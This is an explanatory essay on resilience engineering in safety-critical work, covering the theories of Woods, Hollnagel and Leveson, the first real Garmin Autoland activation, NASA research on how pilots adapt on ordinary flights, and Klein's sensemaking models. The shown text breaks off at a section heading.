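# Resilience in safety-critical operations: how people handle what no one planned for, and whether AI systems could

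## Reliability, robustness and resilience

Safety-critical operations are activities in which a failure can kill people or do serious damage, such as flying an aircraft, running a nuclear reactor or treating patients in an emergency department. They are mostly routine. Engineers design equipment to work within known limits, managers write procedures for the situations they expect, and operators (the pilots, controllers, nurses and control-room engineers who run the system directly) train on both. Occasionally an event falls outside this preparation, and the outcome then depends on whether the people and machines involved can work in ways nobody planned.

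Resilience engineering studies this second ability. Safety researchers developed the field in the 2000s. They thought that lists of component failures explained too little about complex operations. The guidebook *Resilience engineering in practice* reports that industry and academia have taken an interest since 2004, and it lists practitioners in aviation, patient safety, and offshore exploration and production among the early adopters. The field's central claim is that coping with the unforeseen is a separate ability, which a system can lack even when its routine work is excellent. The claim applies equally to people, organizations, and the AI systems that take over parts of their work.

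### The basic terms

Reliability is the probability that a system does its specified job under stated conditions for a stated time. A car that starts on 999 winter mornings out of 1,000 is reliable at starting, but that figure does not apply to a morning colder than any of those 1,000. Reliability is also different from safety. In *Safety-III*, Nancy Leveson (2026), a safety engineer at MIT and a sharp critic of resilience engineering, points out that a gun that fires every time is just as reliable in a crowded mall as in an empty desert, but firing it is safe only in the desert.

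Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbances that someone foresaw and designed for. A roof built for the heaviest snow in the local records is robust against snow up to that weight. The range of situations that a system's design, procedures and training cover is its competence envelope. For a driver who learned in a warm city, the envelope includes traffic jams and heavy rain but not black ice. Extra robustness moves the edge of the envelope outward but does not remove it. The engineer David Woods argues in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* that every system has such an edge, because resources are finite and the world changes. He adds that the edge moves, and that the people responsible for a system usually overestimate how far out it lies.

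Some systems are brittle, meaning that their performance collapses suddenly when events push them past their competence envelope. A ticket website is brittle if it serves 10,000 buyers without delay but shows everyone an error page when there are 11,000. Woods borrowed the idea from materials science, where a brittle part carries its load until it snaps.

Here, a surprise is an event that shows that the model behind a plan is wrong. A flat tire is rare, but it isn't a surprise, because the manufacturer foresaw it and put a spare in the trunk. A driver who arrives at a river and finds that the bridge on the map no longer exists has had a surprise, because the map was wrong. Organizations can easily miss this distinction because they tend to classify both kinds of event as unlikely.

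Adaptive capacity is the potential to change how one works in order to handle an event, and it exists before the event occurs. A cook with eggs, rice and some general skill can make dinner without an oven, and has that capacity before the oven breaks. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods treats this timing as important because it lets researchers look for the capacity before anything has gone wrong. Adaptive capacity also includes the ability to check whether a plan still fits and keep following it when it does. Woods's model case is space shuttle mission control, whose staff became skilled at handling anomalies while expecting that the next one would match nothing they had rehearsed.

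### Two accounts of resilience

The word "resilience" has several meanings, and much confusion comes from switching between them. Woods groups them into four, which the Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* restates for military planners. A hospital that loses electricity can illustrate all four.

- Rebound: the power comes back and the hospital returns to its previous level of service.
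- Robustness: the backup generator starts, as its designers intended, and treatment continues.
- Graceful extensibility: the generator fails too, and the staff ventilate patients by hand, move the sickest to another hospital and postpone everything that can wait.
- Sustained adaptability: over the years, as equipment, patients and threats change, the hospital keeps renewing its ability to do such things.

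Rebound describes an outcome but does not explain why one hospital recovered and another did not. Robustness explains more, but only for disturbances the designers anticipated. Woods coined "graceful extensibility" for the third sense of resilience, the opposite of brittleness, in which a system extends its performance beyond its normal limits when surprised. From here on, "resilience" alone means roughly this, the ability to keep meeting essential goals when events go beyond what anyone foresaw.

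Woods thinks that making a system more robust against the disturbances on the list can make it less resilient. He relies on work by Jean Carlson and John Doyle (2000), who showed that systems tuned to perform well under the disturbances they were built for can become fragile under others. A hospital that removes spare beds and cross-trained staff because its generator has never failed is more efficient on ordinary days but has less to draw on if the generator fails.

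Erik Hollnagel, the other leading theorist of the field, uses a broader definition. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (Hollnagel, 2009) defines a resilient system as one that can adjust its functioning before, during or after changes and disturbances, so that it continues to perform as required after a mishap and under continuous stress. A later version, in the *Epilogue* on a method called the Resilience Analysis Grid, adds that the system must sustain its operations under both expected and unexpected conditions.

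Hollnagel divides resilience into four abilities. Responding means having the people, equipment and readiness to act on what happens, as when an emergency department keeps a trauma team on call. Monitoring means looking for signs of trouble or opportunity in the near future, both in the system's own performance and in its surroundings, as when a nurse watches the waiting room fill up. Anticipating means considering events and changes that are further off and may never come, as when a manager asks what a heat wave would do to admissions next summer. Learning draws on successes as well as failures. Herrera (2018), in *Resilience Engineering and Indicators of Resilience*, notes that it includes the stories staff tell each other about how the work gets done, as well as what is recorded in databases.

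Hollnagel and Woods have worked together for decades and agree that resilience is something a system does, but they define its limits differently. Hollnagel's definition includes responses to expected conditions, so the generator that starts when it is supposed to is part of resilient performance. Woods calls that robustness and considers resilience to begin where the generator's design assumptions end. Both men list anticipation, readiness to respond and learning as abilities, but Hollnagel adds monitoring, while Woods adds synchronizing, which means adjusting how people in different roles and at different levels coordinate as events speed up. Hollnagel's list fits a single system that monitors itself and its environment, whereas Woods is concerned with many units with limited resources, each of which can do its own job well and still get in the way of the others.

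Hollnagel and Woods also differ on what resilience is for. On his web page *Resilience Engineering*, Hollnagel wants to detach the idea from safety altogether and include the ability to seize opportunities. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since Woods also mentions opportunities but focuses on the threat of collapse. Woods's narrower concept is more useful for safety-critical work because it distinguishes carrying out a prepared response from finding one when the preparation has failed, a distinction that Hollnagel's definition doesn't require.

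### Why a failure rate cannot measure resilience

The usual measure of safety is a failure rate, such as accidents per million flights or errors per thousand prescriptions. According to the *Epilogue*, resilience cannot be measured by counting accidents or incidents, because it is a process rather than something a system has.

Suppose two ambulance dispatch centers, A and B, each receive 1,000 emergency calls a day. Each is designed for up to 1,500 and, within that limit, fails to answer one call in 10,000. Center A relies on software that locks up when the queue grows past its limit. Dispatchers at center B can shorten their questions, pass minor cases to a doctors' line and call in off-duty colleagues. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is the one Woods describes.

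| Calls in one day | Share of calls that A fails to answer | Share of calls that B fails to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,500 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2,000 | 60% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 20% |

For ten years no day brings more than 1,500 calls. Each center takes about 3.65 million calls and misses about 365. An inspector who compares the two records finds no difference, and more years of the same data would not help. The overall failure rate F is a weighted average,

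F = (1 − q) × f_in + q × f_out,

where f_in is the failure rate inside the envelope, f_out the failure rate outside it, and q the share of calls that arrive outside it. As long as q is zero, f_out drops out of the equation. The record fits a center that would lose nine calls in ten just as well as it fits one that would lose two.

Then a flood brings 3,000 calls in a day. Center A misses 2,700 of them and center B misses 600. Over the whole period, A has still answered 99.92 percent of its calls and B 99.97 percent. These rates look reassuring because they average the flood day with ten years of ordinary days.

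The value of f_out depends on the event, so the flood alone cannot establish it for other events. If the next surprise is a disease that keeps half the staff at home, center B loses the people its flexibility depended on and might do worse than A. To estimate resilience, we therefore need to look at what a system could draw on and how it has handled events near or beyond its edge. Woods proposes tracking how much of a system's capacity to respond remains unused as demands grow, which a count of past failures does not measure.

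### An emergency modelled in advance

Garmin Autoland, an automatic landing system for small aircraft, shows how good robustness can be and where it stops. It is designed mainly for when the only pilot on board becomes incapacitated. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it starts on its own if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. It then selects an airport, calculates a route around terrain and bad weather, informs air traffic control, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. It received its first certification in May 2020, and by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had it, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*.

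Garmin Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, as Garmin confirmed in a statement in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes the flight. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers when the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Garmin's emergency functions engaged automatically. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, broadcast its intentions on the emergency and tower frequencies, flew a wide circle to line up with the runway and landed.

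The loss of pressure was not a surprise in the sense defined above, because Garmin's engineers had modelled it. According to The Air Current, abnormally low cabin pressure triggers Emergency Descent Mode, which takes the aircraft down automatically, and sustained use of that mode is one of the designed triggers for Autoland. The event was dangerous and unprecedented for this product, but it was within the competence envelope, and the system followed a plan that people had made years earlier.

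Contrary to the plan, both pilots were conscious when the automatic voice reported "pilot incapacitation." A pilot flying nearby heard someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure a couple of times and then go silent. The tower handled the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) includes a Federal Aviation Administration statement that the pilot lost contact with controllers. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the crew had decided to leave the system engaged because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, the cause of the pressure loss was unknown, and the emergency function could only be used in full. They watched it fly and were ready to take over.

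That account comes from a company with an interest in showing that its crew was in command. If it is right, the software carried out a response, and the pilots judged whether that response suited their actual emergency, which differed from the one in the broadcast. The mismatch did no harm in this case, because a controller who believes the pilots are incapacitated will still clear the runway.

The landing is also weak evidence of reliability. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that it was still the only recorded real-world activation nearly ten months later. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 percent. Trust in the system has to rest mainly on its certification testing, which covers the emergencies that engineers thought to include.

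### Safety-I and Safety-II

Hollnagel turned the contrast between preventing failure and adapting to conditions into a general criticism of safety management. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper written for health care, defines Safety-I as the state in which as few things as possible go wrong. Managers who think this way wait for an accident or identify a risk, look for the cause, and then remove it or put a barrier in front of it. According to the white paper, this approach is based on the assumption that a system can be taken apart into components that each either work or fail. Managers then see people, the most variable component, mainly as a hazard.

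In the Safety-II view, safety means that as many things as possible go right, which happens because people keep adjusting their work to the conditions they find. For example, a nurse reorders her round when a patient deteriorates, and a surgeon changes the plan when the anatomy differs from the scan. The same adjustments occasionally combine to cause an accident. Managers should therefore study ordinary work as well as its breakdowns. If one operation in 10,000 fails, almost all the reports, databases and investigators deal with that failure and not with the 9,999 successes.

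The argument gets stronger as an industry's safety record improves. If there were no accidents, Safety-I would have nothing to measure, and a manager could not show that money spent on safety had achieved anything. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, which applies the argument to air traffic management, starts from 2012, then aviation's safest year on record.

Leveson's reply was scathing, and it carries some weight because she had co-edited one of the field's founding books with Hollnagel and Woods in 2006. In *Safety III* (2020), she calls Safety-I a straw man. In 40 years she had never met an engineer who believed that designers could foresee everything, and engineers have a stock phrase, "unknown unknowns," for what they miss. Safety engineers also don't wait for accidents. They use hazard analysis to find system states that could lead to a loss, then try to design those states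 out, just as hospitals sterilize instruments before anyone catches an infection. In response to the claim that conventional safety treats people as a hazard, she argues that designers keep operators in highly automated systems precisely because operators can deal with what the design left out. Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, also objected in 2022 that the field misdescribes conventional safety practice.

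Her second complaint is that "going right" is too vague to manage by. A chemical plant can meet its daily production quota while releasing more poison into the river, so more things going right need not mean fewer going wrong. She also doubts that past success is a reliable guide to safety. Each uneventful treatment with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, strengthened a false belief that it was safe. Hospitals used it hundreds of times before a design flaw and a gradual change in how operators worked led to a massive overdose.

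Leveson is more convincing on the history, because she gives specific counterexamples to the white paper's broad account of what safety managers "tacitly assumed." Hollnagel and his co-authors soften the contrast by recommending that organizations combine the two approaches and keep many existing methods. Leveson thinks this makes matters worse, since it raises the question of why anyone needed to discredit those methods first. But her criticism does not refute their observation about where attention goes, because an industry can practice excellent hazard analysis and still collect almost no information on how its operators get through an ordinary difficult day.

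Leveson's warning about success holds for the uneventful Therac-25 treatments, from which people learned nothing about the machine's limits. Woods recommends studying a different kind of success, in which people caught and resolved a surprise before it did damage. These cases do show where the limits are, although Leveson says people can learn that only by crossing them.

The two sides disagree less about adaptation than their tone suggests. Leveson calls flexibility and adaptability important goals, and insists that designers have to build them into the whole system. Operators need to learn that something has gone wrong while there is still time to act, and they need some means of intervening. The operators at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 were highly trained, but their skill could not make up for the instruments and means of control they lost when the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in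 the basement. Leveson's argument corrects a tendency in Safety-II writing to treat resilience as a quality of front-line staff, and it fits Woods's view that adaptive capacity depends on what is in place before the event.

### High-reliability organizations

Earlier research had already studied organizations that cope well with danger. In the 1980s, a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began to observe aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, which might be expected to have frequent accidents but did not. The group called these high-reliability organizations. On a carrier's flight deck, they found a strict hierarchy that loosened when the pace rose, so that whoever understood the problem made the decisions, regardless of rank.

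The psychologist Karl Weick and his colleagues concluded from such cases that an organization that repeats the same actions whatever happens will fail when conditions change. In the organizations they admired, outcomes stayed constant because people varied their actions while paying steady attention to early signs of trouble. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later listed "commitment to resilience" among five habits of such organizations. Reliability in this sense includes adaptation, so it differs from the engineer's reliability, which is the probability of doing a specified job under stated conditions. In the terms defined earlier, Weick and his colleagues claim that these organizations are both reliable and resilient.

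Torgeir Haavik, a Norwegian safety researcher, argued in 2021 that resilience engineering adds little to this theory. The two overlap heavily, since both value front-line expertise, close attention to weak signals and learning from near misses, and resilience engineering has sometimes presented these as discoveries. But Woods adds an account of how performance changes at the edge, how a system uses up its ability to respond, and why units that each perform well can fail together. These ideas help investigators know what to look for before an accident more than a list of good habits does.

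Leveson rejects both schools and argues that high-reliability researchers confuse reliability with safety. That criticism applies better to the usual meaning of "reliability" than to Weick's use of the word. Her evidence from two disasters, the Texas City refinery explosion of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, is harder to dismiss. She helped write accident reports on both, and she says the organizations involved had followed high-reliability principles "religiously." These cases are evidence against treating adherence to the principles as proof of safety, but they can't show that the principles fail in general, because she picked cases that ended in disaster.

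A further difficulty may be that researchers identified high-reliability organizations largely by their low accident rates, and dispatch centers A and B both had low rates until the flood. The carriers are persuasive examples of resilience because observers on deck watched crews rearrange their work under pressure. When we know only an organization's accident record, we can't tell which of the two centers it resembles, even if it is called highly reliable.

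## What operators contribute on ordinary days, and how it is measured

In commercial aviation, NASA researchers have tried to collect the information about ordinary work that Hollnagel found missing, partly because of an argument about automation. In a 2016 white paper on air taxis, Uber noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that reaching full autonomy as quickly as possible was the safest course. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) objected that any estimate of how safe aircraft would be without pilots is suspect until researchers know what pilots do to keep them safe.

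### NASA's calculation

Jon Holbrook later quantified the pilots' contribution. His paper *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions*, presented at the International Symposium on Aviation Psychology (2021), compared successful interventions with errors over ten years of flying. *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?* (2025), by his NASA colleague Immanuel Barshi, gives the full calculation. It starts from Boeing's worldwide figures for 2007 to 2016, when commercial jets made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents, defined here as the loss of the aircraft or at least one death.

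There were 388 accidents in 244,000,000 departures. Reviews of past accidents implicate human error in up to 80 percent of them, which would be up to 310 of the 388. The other 243,999,612 flights had no accident. Observers had found that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights, which would be 48,799,922 of these.

| | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
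| Attributed to human intervention | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| Not attributed to human intervention | 195,199,690 | 78 |
| Total | 243,999,612 | 388 |

Dividing 48,799,922 by 310 gives about 157,400. Holbrook concludes that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident their error contributes to.

The 80 percent is a rough figure. It is the top of a 70 to 80 percent range from a book published in 2003, so it cannot describe these 388 accidents. But Holbrook's choice of the higher figure works against his own case, because with 70 percent the ratio would rise to about 180,000.

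### What the ratio leaves out

The 20 percent figure needs careful interpretation. It comes from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a working group of people from the Federal Aviation Administration, airlines, manufacturers and a pilots' union. The report used Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights. The observers noted a malfunction as a threat on one flight in five.

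According to the working group, pilots regularly manage such malfunctions with procedures and checklists. A crew that responds to a warning by finding and following the right checklist has done something valuable, but it has stayed inside its competence envelope. The group also found cases, which it calls rare, where a malfunction had no checklist or multiple failures called for several checklists at once. In one example, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 temporarily went out of control near Perth in 2005 after software accepted data from a sensor already known to be faulty. The aircraft's documentation gave the crew no specific instructions for this. Holbrook's 48.8 million interventions include both trained routine and this kind of adaptation, but nobody knows in what proportion. The proportion may also be changing, since people in the industry told the working group that failures without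 a checklist could be getting more common as aircraft electronics become more closely integrated.

The two columns of the table also count different things. Among the accidents, "human intervention" means an error, while among the other flights it means dealing with a malfunction. The calculation therefore includes every malfunction the pilots dealt with, however minor, but only those errors that ended in an accident. It leaves out errors on flights that landed safely, which are common. The same audits covered unstabilized approaches, in which an aircraft near the ground is too fast, too high or otherwise not settled for landing. Airline rules generally require crews to break off such an approach and go around, but in 97 percent of cases the crew continued and landed safely, sometimes a little farther down the runway than intended.

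A little algebra shows what drives the result. With N departures and A accidents, the ratio is

R = 0.2 × (N − A) / (0.8 × A) ≈ 0.25 × N / A.

This ratio is a quarter of the number of flights per accident. If a better terrain warning system halved the number of accidents and the two percentages stayed the same, the ratio would double, even though pilots had done nothing new. Barshi drops the percentages, reasoning that pilots intervene in some way on every flight and that human limitations, including those of designers and managers, lie behind every accident. He therefore arrives at 628,865 safe flights for each accident. That figure is the inverse of the accident rate, and it would be the same whether or not the pilots' interventions had kept those flights safe.

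We can't say how many flights pilots saved, because nobody knows how many of the 48.8 million would have crashed without them. If it was one in 1,000, pilots prevented 48,800 accidents, far more than the 310 that involved human error, but if it was one in a million, they prevented about 49. It is also unclear what "without them" means, because today's airliners are built to have pilots, and the realistic alternative is an automated system that would handle some of the malfunctions too.

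The calculation is more useful for finding the break-even point for such a system. Suppose the system had replaced the pilots on all these flights and avoided all 310 accidents attributed to human error. It would still have had to manage the malfunctions. If one in 157,000 of the flights with malfunctions had then ended in an accident, the system would have lost as many aircraft as it saved. A system that landed 99.999 percent of those flights safely would have had 488 accidents instead of 310. The calculation can't show whether a machine could do better than that, but it does refute Uber's reasoning, because a list of accidents involving pilot error contains no information about the accidents a replacement would have caused.

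The calculation also quantifies Hollnagel's point about where attention goes, since analysts learn about human performance mainly from a few hundred flights out of 244 million. Still, studying failures has helped make flying safer. According to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a US government and industry team set out in 1998 to reduce commercial aviation's fatality rate by working through known risks, and by 2007 the rate had fallen by 83 percent. The working group credits better engines, training and warning systems, as well as pilots' ability to adapt.

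### Interviews and flight recorders

For the 2019 study, Holbrook and colleagues tried to find out which actions help. They interviewed 21 airline pilots at a US airport during breaks between flights, and asked each to describe a specific unplanned or unexpected event from routine operations. They coded the transcripts line by line, sorting what the pilots had done into Hollnagel's four abilities (anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning).

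The pilots described many small adjustments. They anticipated when a published arrival route would not work, and prepared to abandon the landing in case the aircraft ahead did not leave the runway. They listened to voices on the radio for signs that another crew was inexperienced or under stress. Some delayed a decision because acting without a missing piece of information could have made things worse. After hitting a bird, pilots reported it on the shared frequency, which took some effort and did not help their own aircraft but warned the crew behind. The researchers drew up 17 strategies from the interviews, such as "anticipate resource gaps," which means comparing the fuel, time or attention available with what the crew will need in the next few minutes.

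The researchers also questioned 12 airport tower controllers, who had an average of 33 years of experience. Nine said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure specified, and seven of these said they did so at least daily. Ten of the 12 improvised on standard procedures at least daily. All 12 said they showed resilient performance at work, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had opened each session with a presentation on the principles of resilience engineering, and few professionals would then say their own work lacked resilience. The answers about decisions that no procedure specified are more informative because they concern specific behavior.

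The controllers' comments also help explain why the records contain so little about what they do well. All of them had filed incident reports, but none had used one for this purpose. They described adapting to routine disturbances as "what they get paid to do." The forms reinforce this habit. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports, had 14 categories for the type of anomaly and 17 for the main problem, but only four for the controller's response.

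Interviews depend on memory, so the researchers looked for two of the strategies in flight-recorder data. They wanted to see whether pilots act early to avoid coming in too fast. They trained a neural network on 500 flights that were above the speed limit at 1,000 feet and 500 that were not, to detect the patterns that precede excess speed. They then searched the uneventful flights for moments when the predicted risk rose and fell again. On one flight, the crew had selected a higher speed than usual for that point in the descent. When the selected speed came down, the nose rose slightly, the aircraft slowed, and the predicted risk dropped sharply.

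The researchers interpret this as a pilot heading off a problem, which fits what the interviewed pilots said they do. But a recorder doesn't store intentions, and a false alarm would also look like a high score followed by a normal approach. Telling the two apart would require an interview with the crew.

The other analysis concerned a check that pilots must make at some point before takeoff, moving the rudder, ailerons and elevators through their full range. They can choose when to do it. On 980 departures from Barcelona, 48.8 percent of crews did it at the same right-angle turn onto the taxiway alongside the runway, and none did it before starting to taxi. At that turn only one route remains, and the crew can probably see the line of aircraft waiting to take off. The researchers think pilots fitted the check into a moment when they had attention to spare. This takes skill, but under the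 definitions used here it is hardly evidence of resilience, since nothing unforeseen had happened. The NASA study counts it because Hollnagel's definition includes expected conditions.

Holbrook and colleagues point out that existing lists of "positive" actions include rejecting a takeoff and going around, though neither is always the safer choice. Analysts tend to judge an action by whether the flight ended well. But in a very safe system, a crew's foolish risk usually does no harm, because there are so many other chances to catch the mistake. Crews that leave a written procedure may be adapting well or drifting into bad habits. In an earlier analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, Stewart and colleagues found that only 12.4 percent kept fully to the published arrival path, and flight tracks alone can't explain why the others deviated from it.

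### Watching crews at work

An observer in the cockpit can notice more than a recorder captures, but has to know what to look for. Errors and warning lights are clear cues to take notes, while anticipation often produces no such signal. In a paper for the International Symposium on Aviation Psychology, Mumaw, Billman and Holbrook give the example of a pilot who saw that his colleague was overwhelmed with radio calls during taxi and had the relief pilot complete the checklist instead. An observer could record that the relief pilot read out the checklist but miss the reason. The observer has to infer the pilot's intention, which he may not have put into words even to himself, and two observers may infer different ones.

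Barbara Holder has watched crews on several types of airliner on five continents. Her slides for the talk *The “Good” Pilot* (Holder, 2025) describe ground staff who bring the crew information when it suits the staff rather than when the crew needs it. Pilots protect themselves by telling the person to wait, and after an interruption they check which step they completed last. They also do tasks early, while the workload is low, to gain time for later. Holder considers these skills critical but reports that the usual ways of assessing them are subjective and hard to standardize. In her view, the field still lacks the quantitative measures needed to identify which patterns of behavior separate better pilots from worse ones.

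### Pilots' own accounts

Voluntary safety reports are a cheaper source, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System holds more than 1.5 million of them. Pilots and controllers usually write them after something has gone wrong, but they often also describe how they got out of trouble. At the same 2021 symposium, Feldman, Barshi, Smith and Matthews showed how one might read these reports for resilient behavior.

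In one report, a crew was descending into Charlotte on a published arrival route. The first officer had programmed the flight computer for the runway he expected. The aircraft was then too high and too fast, and the captain told him to slow down. An air traffic controller noticed the problem and turned the aircraft around so that it could line up again. The first officer wrote afterwards that he had learned "the hard way" that this aircraft would not descend and slow down at the same time. In another report, a pilot had taken off without the controllers' release, even though he had written a reminder at the bottom of his clearance. When he had to wait for a release again on the next flight, he put the checklist between the throttles, where he could not miss it, and repeated "hold for release" in every radio call.

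The researchers used these reports to show the difficulties of the method and did not try to count how often such behavior occurs. Pilots almost never use the vocabulary of resilience engineering, so a keyword search misses most of what they did. The same action can also fit several categories. When the first officer predicted the runway, he was both anticipating and using what he had learned on earlier flights.

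A more serious weakness is their premise that nearly every report demonstrates resilience because its author survived to write it. This judges performance by outcome, which the 2019 study warned against, and a crew that was merely lucky also survives to write a report. The collection can provide good examples but not rates, because people choose whether to report.

A NASA survey of pilots comes closer to measuring a rate. In *The contribution of pilots to resilience in normal operations*, Billman, Hobbs and colleagues asked two groups of Boeing 737 pilots 49 questions about their most recent flight, from the start of the descent to landing. One group was 25 paid participants, nearly all of whom replied. The other was 65 check captains, senior pilots who assess their colleagues, and only about 22 percent of those invited took part.

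The pilots reported that about 21 percent of the flights were not "textbook," meaning that they had to think beyond standard procedures to complete the flight successfully. This is close to the 20 percent in Holbrook's calculation, but it measures something different. The survey question covers difficulties of any kind, including weather and traffic, and excludes malfunctions that a checklist dealt with, so it is a better indicator of everyday adaptation than Holbrook's malfunction figure. With only 90 respondents, however, the true share for flights like these could easily be anywhere from 14 to 31 percent, even if those who replied were typical.

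One pilot described a late change of runway. Another was settled on the approach, with the flaps out, when a controller asked for 10 knots more speed and a much steeper descent. The pilot had to retract some flap and disconnect the automatic approach mode to comply. These situations demand skill, though an experienced airline pilot has probably met most of them before.

Billman and colleagues also warn that human adaptability can allow bad designs and procedures to persist. If crews always cope with an arrival route that is too steep, the flights land normally and the route's designers see nothing to correct. The Charlotte report seems to be an example. The captain later phoned a colleague about the arrival, who told him it was "a huge ongoing issue." Other crews had presumably been working around the problem for some time. Their success protected their passengers, but it also hid a fixable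 fault that each new crew had to discover in flight.

### The Resilience Analysis Grid

The instruments so far record what individuals did, but Hollnagel designed the Resilience Analysis Grid to assess what a whole organization is able to do. It breaks each of his four abilities down into specific questions, 79 in his original proposal. People who know the organization grade it on each question, from "excellent" to "missing." One question is how far risk awareness is part of the organization's culture. The grades can show, for instance, that a hospital responds quickly but learns little afterwards.

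Hollnagel meant the questions as a starting point for users to adapt to their own field. Billman and colleagues built their survey around the same four abilities, but asked individual pilots about behavior instead of asking an organization about its culture. The survey items illustrate what each ability looks like in a cockpit.

| Ability | Sample item from the pilot survey, paraphrased | Form of answer |
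|---|---|---|
| Anticipating | I could tell what the other pilot was about to do next | Scale from "rarely or never" to "always" |
| Monitoring | Did listening to the traffic ahead give you any useful information? | Yes or no, then a list of what it was |
| Responding | How did you deal with the controllers' instructions during the arrival? | List, including "could not comply" and "required speed brakes" |
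| Learning | Did this flight teach you anything you could use on later ones? | Yes or no, then free text |

On the monitoring question, 64 percent said they had learned something useful from the radio, and 36 percent said they had listened without learning anything. None said they had not listened. That may be true, or some pilots may have given the answer that made them look conscientious, a bias Billman and colleagues list among the weaknesses of their survey. They also wonder whether some respondents were repeating phrases from their training courses.

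A score on such a grid would be most useful if it predicted how well an organization copes with later trouble, but the NASA work provides no evidence that it does. The 2019 study used the grid's categories to sort behavior but did not score anyone, and the pilot survey did not compare answers with later performance. Billman and colleagues ask whether resilience can be measured at all, and suggest that surveys like theirs may be more useful for prompting discussion. Until someone shows that organizations with high scores cope better, a grid is best used as a structured way for an organization to discuss its weak points.

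Accident statistics are a poor measure of what operators contribute on ordinary days. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that where one operation in ten million ends in a fatal accident, the effect of a single safety measure can take up to six years to become visible. Thousands of other things change in the meantime. The underlying problem, which Holbrook and Null (2023) put to psychologists in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, is how to measure performance whose result is that nothing happens.

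### Ordinary variation and real novelty

None of these methods is likely to record people handling an event that nobody foresaw. The interviewers asked about unexpected events, but only in routine operations, and the survey covered each pilot's latest flight. If a true surprise happened on one flight in a million, the chance of finding one among 90 flights would be about 0.009 percent. The neural network had learned to recognize only one well-known kind of bad approach. The safety reports are most likely to contain something new because there are so many, but they leave out crews who died and people who chose not to report.

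Simulators could make up for this, since an experimenter can present a surprise to every crew. Holbrook thinks researchers have used them badly. Good crews make so few mistakes that experimenters who want to study errors end up inventing situations far removed from real flying. He proposes using more representative scenarios and studying the crew's successful actions. This would improve the evidence about ordinary days, but it would move simulators further from the events that matter most for resilience in the narrower sense.

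Everyday adaptation may well help crews when something new happens. A crew that saves time and shares information out of habit will probably have more of both in an emergency. But the habit could also mislead them. Pilots who have adapted successfully to hundreds of late runway changes have learned which cues matter in that situation, and a new problem may have different cues, or none they recognize. To find out whether everyday adaptation helps, researchers would have to observe the same crews on ordinary flights and in a situation outside their training, which the NASA studies did not do.

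## Noticing that a situation is not the one prepared for

People have to notice that a situation is outside their training before they can adapt to it. This is often difficult because the first signs of a new problem tend to look like those of a familiar one. A pilot who sees a strange speed reading has probably had a faulty sensor before, and will think of that first.

### Recognition and violated expectations

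In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire commanders make decisions under time pressure and found that they rarely compared options. In his recognition-primed decision model, an experienced person recognizes a situation as a familiar type, which brings to mind which cues to watch, what to expect next, which goals are realistic, and what action usually works. The commander imagines carrying out the action and goes ahead unless he foresees a problem, in which case he changes the plan or considers another.

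People can check whether they have recognized a situation correctly by comparing what happens with what they expected. In a case from Klein's book *Sources of Power* (1998), a lieutenant led his crew into a house with what appeared to be a kitchen fire. They sprayed water on it, but it didn't die down as a kitchen fire should. The living room was too hot for a fire that size, and the fire was too quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in a basement he didn't know about.

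The lieutenant noticed that his understanding of the situation was wrong without knowing what the right one was, and acted on that alone. But the story is famous because the floor collapsed. Commanders who felt the same unease and pulled out of an ordinary kitchen fire left no such story, so we can't judge from this case how often the feeling is right.

Gary Klein later developed a broader account, the *Data-Frame Theory*, with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman. According to the theory, people make sense of a situation by fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. A frame is an explanation that also guides the search for more data. Jennifer Phillips, a researcher at Klein's company, describes it as a story, script or map that people use to select and interpret information. Because the frame influences where people look, it can keep them from finding the evidence against it.

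Suppose a driver fills her tank, and an hour later the fuel gauge reads a quarter full. She can preserve her frame, "the car is fine," by deciding that the gauge is faulty, or question that frame by looking under the car for a leak. If she finds a puddle, she needs a new frame, in which the car is a fire hazard. Things she had ignored, such as a faint smell in the garage, then become evidence.

People are often right to keep their frame when a reading contradicts it, because gauges do fail. This becomes dangerous when they explain away each anomaly separately and never consider them together.

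### Fixation, plan continuation and startle

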